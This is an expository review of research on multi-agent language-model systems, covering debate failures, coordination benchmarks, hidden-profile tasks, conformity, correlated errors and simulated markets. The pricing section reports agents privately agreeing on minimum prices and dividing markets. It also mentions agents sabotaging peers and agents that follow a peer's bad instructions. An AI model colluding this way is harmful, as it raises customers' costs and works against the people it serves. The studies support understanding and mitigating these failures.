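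In fault injection, researchers insert a known fault and watch what happens. For example, they could put a wrong sales figure in one agent's message and see whether any later agent flags it. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing groups of agents this way. Another tool, AgentChaos, alters the responses the language model returns.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can insert faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It records matching traces of normal and disturbed runs, but developers still have to compare them by hand.

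Injecting faults also lets researchers study those that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. Researchers can show this way that a certain fault would ruin a project, but they still need a collection of ordinary traces to learn how often agents make that mistake on their own.

### How debates go wrong

Agents fail differently when they debate a question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on topics including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They studied 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The debates used small and medium-sized open models, from LLaMA 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Language models did most of the labeling, and their labels matched human ones fairly well on a sample of 200 failed debates.

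Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9 percent of these debates, and failures in reaching a consensus in 83.4 percent. Pitre and colleagues then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones, using a labeling model that wasn't shown the outcomes. Of the successful debates, 91.2 percent still contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
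| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover | 37% | 94% |

Pitre and colleagues found that reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and conclude that what matters is whether agents correct their mistakes. This is partly circular, because a debate in which agents corrected their mistakes would usually have ended with the right answer and would not have been counted as a failure. The figure for early agreement is more useful because early agreement happens while a developer could still step in.

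Debate still helped more than it hurt on average. About 39 percent of groups started with a correct majority, and about 56 percent finished with the right answer. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong majorities and led about 9 percent of the right ones to a wrong answer. On the ethics questions, though, groups did worse after debate.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did giving them roles or a hierarchy. But letting them look things up cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent, so their main problem on those questions was probably a lack of facts.

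One group structure can also look better than another because its agents have better information. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to rule this out by changing only how the agents coordinated. They gave five arrangements the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, and asked each to forecast 100 yes-or-no events from a prediction market. The agents couldn't search the web, and the events were settled after the model's training data ended.

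They wanted to predict what kind of error each arrangement would make. For this they split the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happens, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

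Suppose half of the events happen. A cautious group that always answers 50 percent has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, and scores 0.25. A bolder group answers 90 percent for half of the events, of which 70 percent happen, and 10 percent for the rest, of which 30 percent happen. Its reliability and resolution are both 0.2², or 0.04, so it also scores 0.25. The total score doesn't show that only the bolder group can tell likelier events from less likely ones, or that it is overconfident.

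Three of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's five predictions came out in the expected direction. But with only 100 events, no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The arrangements also used different amounts of computation. The study is therefore more useful for its method than for choosing an arrangement.

### Do single agents fail in the same way?

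Many failures in these records could happen without a group. For example, the agent that answered the wrong question about John's money could have done so alone. Only two of MAST's 14 failure modes require a second agent by definition: withholding information from it and ignoring its input. Together they make up less than 3 percent of the labels. Three more modes usually involve another agent (disobeying a role, restarting a conversation and not asking for clarification), and including them raises the share to about 13 percent.

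However, a group can make an ordinary failure more likely. In another of Cemri and colleagues' math traces, the assistant correctly says that a question about ribbon doesn't give enough information to solve it, but the second agent keeps telling it to continue. A single agent can also fail to stop, but here the assistant was trying to stop. Since the dataset contains no single-agent runs, it can't show how often groups cause such problems.

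*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for programming, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks two agents to add different features to the same code. For example, one agent may change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup function to the same part of the code. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflict.

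Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. When both have finished, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. A small language model first resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation, so these don't count as failures to cooperate.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about half as often as one agent that had to add both features. Khatua and colleagues found three main problems in the traces:

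- Messages were vague, late or wrong. Agents left direct questions unanswered and sent repetitive status updates.
- Agents broke their promises, for example by ignoring a point where they had agreed to connect their code.
- Agents misjudged what their partners were doing. Some duplicated work despite a warning, and others overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Two pieces of code can merge without a conflict and still not work together. In rare cases, agents coordinated well by dividing up roles or parts of the code, or by negotiating.

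This is good evidence that some failures come from splitting the work, because the single agent used the same model and was given the same features. But the setup is harsh, because neither agent can open the other's files or test the merged program, while a single agent can test its own combined code. A human team would normally merge several times and repair what broke. Part of the gap may disappear if agents can see and test each other's work.

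Agents can't always share a workspace, particularly when they belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private, and adds failures that have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done part of the job.

### Do better models remove the failures?

Some failures come directly from weak models. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse framework running on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In 57 percent of the failures on a set of math problems, the group produced no final answer because the model hadn't followed the required format. Such failures are weak evidence about teamwork, and better models should make them rare.

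Cemri and colleagues' own data show a similar effect. In ChatDev, groups built on CodeLlama-7B averaged 8.0 labeled failures per run, and groups built on the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 2.9. In MetaGPT, the average fell from 5.8 to 2.1, but agents still checked too little in 51 of 100 runs with the stronger model, compared with 55 of 100 with the weaker one.

Failure rates also depended on the framework. With the same Qwen model, agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove the failures, because changing a system's design can help even when the model stays the same. This conclusion doesn't follow, since a better model might remove the same failures without any change in design.

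The best evidence on newer models comes from the August 2026 study in which Anthropic also tested swarms on finding vulnerabilities. For this task, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had virtual machines and a forum, as in the vulnerability test, plus a shared code repository. Each swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

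Anthropic measured what fraction of the agents' pull requests ended up in the main version of the game. It also measured code sharing, the extent to which agents worked on files that others had written. Suppose an agent wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Weighting the others' share of each file by the agent's own share gives a code sharing score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that works only on files it wrote alone scores 0.

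| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but few were merged into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms mostly avoided such conflicts because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

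The objection that better models will solve the problem is therefore partly right. Newer models no longer waste most of their work, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview achieved this mainly by avoiding situations that require coordination. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since human programmers also divide up code to stay out of each other's way. Dividing up the work helps less when a feature has to change many parts of a program at once, as CooperBench's overlapping features do on a small scale.

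General ability alone also doesn't explain coordination. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities, but both kept their agents apart when building the game. Sonnet 5's success might come from something specific in its training, though one model isn't enough evidence to establish that.

It made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, assigned types of teams such as programming and play-testing, or named one agent as chief executive. In an early version where all the agents started at once, 18 out of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop", because they had the same model and nearly the same context.

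All of the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their interfaces were hard to understand. So a high merge rate doesn't mean a swarm made something useful, and the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to better software.

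## Experiments on how groups of agents share information

Researchers can test how well a group shares information by deciding what each agent knows at the start.

### The hidden-profile task

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used a task called the hidden profile to study how groups of people share information. Every member gets the shared facts, plus some facts that nobody else has. The shared facts alone favor the wrong option, but all the facts together favor the right one. The members don't know which of their facts are private.

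Suppose four agents have to choose between two offices, North and South, and every fact counts equally.

| | Facts for South | Facts for North |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by all four agents | 3 | 1 |
| Private to each agent | 0 | 1 |
| What one agent knows at the start | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows in total | 3 | 5 |

All four agents start out preferring South. If one agent mentions its private fact, the other three see a tie, but the one that spoke has learned nothing and still prefers South. Everyone prefers North only after three agents have shared their private facts. If the agents vote immediately, or discuss only what they all know, they will agree on the wrong office.

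Anthropic's August 2026 study ran a version of this task in which groups of four Claude agents made decisions about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. A majority of the group voted for the right option in about 85 percent of episodes with Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 percent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the right option 31 percent of the time, so the other models' groups did about as well as chance or worse.

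Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do better on this task, based mainly on one model that did far better than the rest. A broader study found no such pattern. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1 percent, while GPT-5 groups did little better than groups of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

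In one HiddenBench task, the group has to choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town. Another knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts suggest that the tunnel is unsafe, but neither seems very important alone, which may be why agents don't mention them.

These scores don't measure how often real groups would fail. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually got wrong otherwise. Ordinary decisions may not involve misleading shared facts.

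People find the task hard too. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, and people with all the facts scored 60.4 percent. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 percent with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap to the all-facts score for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups spend much more time on facts members have in common than on facts only one member has.

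### Whether agents fail to share facts or to use them

Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks to find out where it went wrong.

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

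The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, so their main problem was not sharing them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 47 percent on the three tasks also given to people. The rules in the third row are more useful to a developer because they don't require anyone to know which facts matter. Each agent has to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong.

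Longer discussions and larger groups didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Discussion added 35 percentage points for groups of three but less than 1 point for groups of seven. But each group size had different tasks, and groups of seven had only five, so the tasks may explain some of that decline.

Even when agents share a fact, they may not give it enough weight. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that a model gave more weight to facts labeled as known to more members of a group. In the office example, an agent with this bias could hear all four private facts and still choose South.

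In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They split data among 2 to 100 agents and asked questions about all of it. For instance, each agent might get a list of numbers, and the group has to find the largest number overall. Across 30 such tasks, groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, and the two other models did worse. The table compares groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents with a single agent that had all the data.

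| Agents in the group | Finding a maximum and similar tasks: one agent / group | Sorting and similar tasks: one agent / group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

The single agent also got worse as group size increased, because larger groups had more data in total. But the groups performed worse than the single agent at every size, even when there was too much data for one agent to handle well.

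Liu and colleagues argue that agents communicate well but can't combine what they receive. The agents did organize themselves sensibly. For example, to find a maximum, they sent their results to one agent without being told to. Meiklejohn goes further, saying that each agent receives the necessary information but fails to combine it. The runs that Liu and colleagues classified only partly support this. In 28.6 percent of them, an agent received all the data and still got the answer wrong. In more of them, 37.2 percent, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others, which is closer to the failure in HiddenBench. In one of these runs, an agent had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents.

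The two studies also differ in what the agents know. In Silo-Bench, they know that the data is split, so they have a clear reason to ask for the rest. In HiddenBench, an agent can reasonably believe that it already has all the facts.

### Trusting a source that lies

Agents can also trust each other too much. Anthropic tested this by giving one agent, the listener, 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. The listener relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said.

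Suppose three scouts report times of 20, 22 and 60 minutes for one route, and the alternative takes 30. A listener that averages the reports gets 34 minutes and chooses the alternative. If the third scout has already contradicted two others about another route, the listener can ignore its report. The average is then 21 minutes, and the listener correctly chooses the first route.

As the dishonest agent lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. Anthropic compared each model with a simple rule that trusts everyone and a rule that has perfect knowledge. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two rules.

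The test is fairly easy in one respect, because Anthropic scripted the scouts. A real attacker could tell the truth until the listener trusted it, then lie about the most important decision. The test is harder in another respect, because the listener has only 15 decisions in which to learn who is reliable. The experiment shows that some models miss contradictions in the reports they have, but it doesn't test how they would handle an opponent that adapts.

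Better models may not make a group more robust if developers instruct them to trust a peer. Meiklejohn describes a test from the MAS-FIRE project in which one agent was told to accept another's instructions unconditionally. Groups using GPT-5 scored 6.3 percent for robustness, while groups using the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 percent. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

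### The cost of more skepticism

Making agents more skeptical of each other would help against agents that lie, but it could make hidden-profile tasks harder, because in those tasks the decisive fact comes from a single agent and contradicts what the others believe.

In the office example, suppose every agent has shared its private fact. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to a fact it has only heard from a peer, where 1 means full trust. The agent counts 3 facts for South and 2 + 3*w* for North, so it chooses North if *w* is above one third and South if *w* is below. North is the right choice if the peers are honest, but South is right if they made up their facts, so no fixed value of *w* works in both cases.

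An agent can do better if its trust depends on the source. It can reasonably doubt a scout that others have contradicted, but it shouldn't reject a fact just because no one else can confirm it. Anthropic points out that courts do something similar when they discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack the reputations and records needed to make this distinction.

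Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so the trade-off isn't absolute. A more capable model can apparently get better at judging whom to believe, rather than just becoming more or less trusting.

Li and colleagues also told some agents to argue against the others. On a small set of tasks, one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. The Gemini groups had been sharing facts well without a dissenter, and the conflict seems to have interfered with that.

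### When a correct minority gives way

Agents may give up a correct answer even when all agents have the same information. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this in debates between agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agents in a correct minority joined a wrong majority in 22.5 to 51.4 percent of cases, depending on the question set. Agents in a wrong minority joined a correct majority in 65 to 79 percent of cases.

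Stronger models resist a wrong majority better, but not very well. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and a spy may do either. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0 percent. In one of its teams, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6 percent of the time.

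Yet debate helped overall in the same experiment. On puzzles with four characters, groups solved 17 percent before debate and 69 percent after it. Individual agents' accuracy rose from 35 to 77 percent. Wu and colleagues didn't compare these results with those of a single agent given the same budget. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that much of the gain credited to debate comes from the initial majority vote.

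Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win. Unlike the simpler model of discussion covered earlier, it separates what an agent says from what it would answer in private. It uses three rates:

- *c* is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this and states the majority's answer.
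- *a* is the chance that an agent that does so then adopts that answer in private too.
- γ measures how much open disagreement helps. It is the rate at which agents reconsider and become right, minus the rate at which they reconsider and become wrong.

If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the size of the correct minority by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The minority loses members who hide their view and then drop it, and gains members when it speaks up. It grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, or

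*c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.55. When agents hide disagreement 40 percent of the time, the minority grows by 16 percent per round at first. When they hide it 70 percent of the time, it shrinks by 17 percent per round.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. After each round, they asked every agent to answer again and told it that no one else would see this answer. On three of the four sets of tasks, groups gained less from discussion the further *c* was above the threshold. When the researchers made agents always state the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared. Preventing agents from hiding disagreement clearly helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

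Discussion also helped more when the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models hid disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share the facts that supported their own view. This is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5's success in Anthropic's experiment. The results may differ because Mansuri and colleagues let each agent post only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round, so a strong model couldn't argue for its answer.

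An agent's private answer may not be what it "really" believes, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it is. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for evidence inside the model and reports that agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise behind their original answer. An earlier attempt to read the preferred answer at the point where the agent gives its answer failed in all 1,000 cases.

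*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate removed nearly all disagreement and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification vote corrected some errors when held before the debate but none when held after it. Persuasion explained little of the agreement, since most of the disagreement also disappeared when agents just reconsidered their answers or saw the others' answers without any arguments. A system that uses disagreement as a warning sign should therefore record each agent's answer before the agents talk. Following peers can also have worse results than a wrong answer, as in a real attack covered in a later section.

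### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies how this happens when language models settle on a shared convention.

An invented example shows how it is possible. A large group of agents meets in random pairs, and each agent tries to use the same word as its partner. On their own, agents choose word A or word B equally often. After a mismatch, however, an agent using B switches to A 60 percent of the time, while an agent using A switches to B only 40 percent of the time. If *x* is the share of agents using A, each round changes it on average by

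0.6*x*(1 − *x*) − 0.4*x*(1 − *x*) = 0.2*x*(1 − *x*)

This is positive whenever both words are in use. In a group that starts evenly split, A gains 5 points in the first round, and eventually almost everyone uses A. A developer who tested only each agent's first choice would find no bias.

The result can also depend on group size. In a group of four, chance could easily lead everyone to B, but this would almost never happen in a group of a thousand. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* cites work by Flint and colleagues in which the bias of a group of language models changed non-linearly with the group's size. Tests of single agents or small groups may therefore be poor predictors of how a large group behaves.

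### Agents that act alike

Agents built on the same model often make the same choice without influencing each other. In Anthropic's study, for example, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop from the same study, agents could write about anything, yet several of them, across multiple runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

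Agents that use the same strategy can overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot about 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often improves an agent's chance of getting the next slot, but when every agent does it, most of the requests are wasted.

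The queue is weaker evidence of similarity than the story titles because competition could also explain the agents' behavior. People repeatedly reload a page when concert tickets go on sale, though they differ from each other far more than copies of a model do. To separate similarity from competition, Anthropic would need to run the same queue with a mixture of models. It reports figures for only one run, in which all the agents were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more because they will have different histories and developers.

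Some researchers claim that even models from different developers give much the same answers to open-ended requests, an idea known as the Artificial Hivemind. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found the evidence weaker than it had seemed. The original work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, so any two answers to the same request would look similar. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

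### Mistakes shared between developers

The evidence that models are similar is stronger for questions with a right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers.

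Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of the models that get a question wrong choose one tempting answer, 20 percent choose another and 10 percent choose the last. When two models are both wrong, they would then agree 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) even if their mistakes were independent. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than the models' training. Voting won't remove mistakes that the models share, whatever the cause.

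Models from the same company made slightly more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. Models from different companies can also behave alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

Shared mistakes also weaken the case for having one developer's model check another's work. A model grading other models accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company.

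They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none.

### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models seems to help most when they answer separately. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. Pooling votes from different models clearly beat the best single model. But a three-model team that debated for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models on the same budget. The strength of a team's members predicted its accuracy, but their diversity did not. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent accuracy, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6 percent.

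Other debate experiments had mostly similar results. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of small models only occasionally beat the best team built on one model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), a team of GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Mistral model debated general-knowledge questions and scored 63 percent, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 83 percent. These models are old, and the Llama and Mistral models were much weaker than GPT-4o mini, so the result is mainly evidence that adding weak members can hurt a team.

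Mixing different models also doesn't reliably stop agents from conforming. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found about as much conformity in two mixed teams as in teams built on one model. One mixed team scored 62 percent on a set of hard math problems, while its two models scored 39 and 21 percent in teams of their own. The other mixed team scored 25 points below one of its models. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate between five different models raised the quality of their ideas but made the ideas less varied than a vote did.

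The evidence for mixing model families is better when one agent is hostile. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) added an adversary to groups of agents and found that mixed groups did better in every setting than groups from one model family. Wu and colleagues also found a modest but consistent benefit from diversity when the team included strong models.

Most of these mixed teams used small models, often with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mistakes of more accurate models tend to overlap more, so mixing the strongest models of late 2026 could help less.

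## Simulated markets and conflicts of goals

In most of the experiments covered so far, the agents shared a goal, such as producing a correct answer or a working program. Researchers have also given agents separate goals, such as earning their own profits or following instructions from different users. Some of these agents cooperated at their customers' expense, and others sabotaged each other when they could have asked a person for help.

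### Agents that set prices

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

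When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with the same costs could also end up at the same price by competing as hard as possible. Anthropic doesn't report how far the price stayed above 10, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and compared those prices with a competitive benchmark. Each agent received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It couldn't send messages, and it wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program.

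The two products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. The table shows the formula's results for one round.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
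| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Sellers who care only about the current round will both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn about 50 percent more. But if both sellers charge that much, either can earn more for one round by cutting its price to 1.66. According to the theory covered earlier, high prices last only if sellers value future profits enough not to undercut each other.

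Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Nobody had told them to collude, punish price cuts or avoid competing.

### How the prompt changes the price

The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts included instructions to maximize the user's long-run profit and to explore many pricing strategies. The first also included the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

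The first prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and total profits came close to the maximum possible. Only the second prompt stated that low prices attract customers, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the first prompt consistently gave the right answer when Fish and colleagues asked them about it.

Agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reran the simulations from an early round, after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since an agent's stated reasons may have no effect on what it does. However, price wars came up in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, so concern about them is probably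 only part of the explanation.

GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that the results continue to hold with GPT-5.2. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two prompts. The first prompt again led to higher prices and profits, but the agents were less successful at keeping prices high. With the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29 percent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

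When both sellers charge less than the competitive price, each could earn more by raising its price. The DeepSeek agents with the second prompt were therefore often pricing badly. If agents sometimes price too low by mistake, some of the high prices may also be mistakes rather than a strategy for keeping profits up.

The two studies' results on retaliation also conflict. In Fish and colleagues' runs, an agent followed changes in its rival's price more closely with the first prompt, which fits the idea that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. In Garra's runs, agents responded more strongly with the second prompt, the one that led to lower prices. For each dollar the rival's price changed, they moved their next price by about 17 cents with the second prompt and 8 cents with the first. Retaliation therefore doesn't explain why the first prompt raised prices with DeepSeek.

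Sellers can also avoid competition by choosing different products, as the agent in Anthropic's game proposed. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of each product to make and ended up dividing the market among themselves.

Anthropic attributes collusion partly to agents acting alike, but acting alike can also break up cooperation. In another of its experiments, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents all settled on the same strategy, then all betrayed each other at the same moment and lost much of their reward.

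### Ways to bring prices down

Garra also tested three remedies, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. The table shows the average prices in the last 50 rounds.

| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt | Competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| A hidden penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
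| A third seller that sets prices at random | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning helped somewhat, but six of the seven runs with the first prompt still ended above the competitive price. A company that wants its pricing agent to compete therefore can't rely on an instruction alone.

The penalty worked better. Garra's program kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged and multiplied it by the chance that a regulator would notice, which rose with the market's prices. It subtracted the result from the profit shown to the agent. For example, a seller with a running total of 50 and a 2 percent chance of detection would lose 1 from its profit that round. The agents didn't know the rule and saw only that high prices earned them less. Their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

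A real regulator would find this harder. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly from the demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it, and could punish a firm whose costs had gone up if the estimate was bad.

The third seller had the largest effect, although it didn't try to undercut anyone. It picked prices at random around 1.47, and none of the 14 runs with it ended above the new competitive price of 1.38. But regulators can't easily create a new competitor, as Garra acknowledges, and seven runs per combination is too few to measure any of these effects precisely.

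### A simulated marketplace

In Microsoft's simulated market, agents do the buying as well as the selling, whereas customers in a pricing game follow a formula. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented and each represented by an agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another.

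Each customer wants certain items and certain features, and an order that lacks any of them is worthless. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

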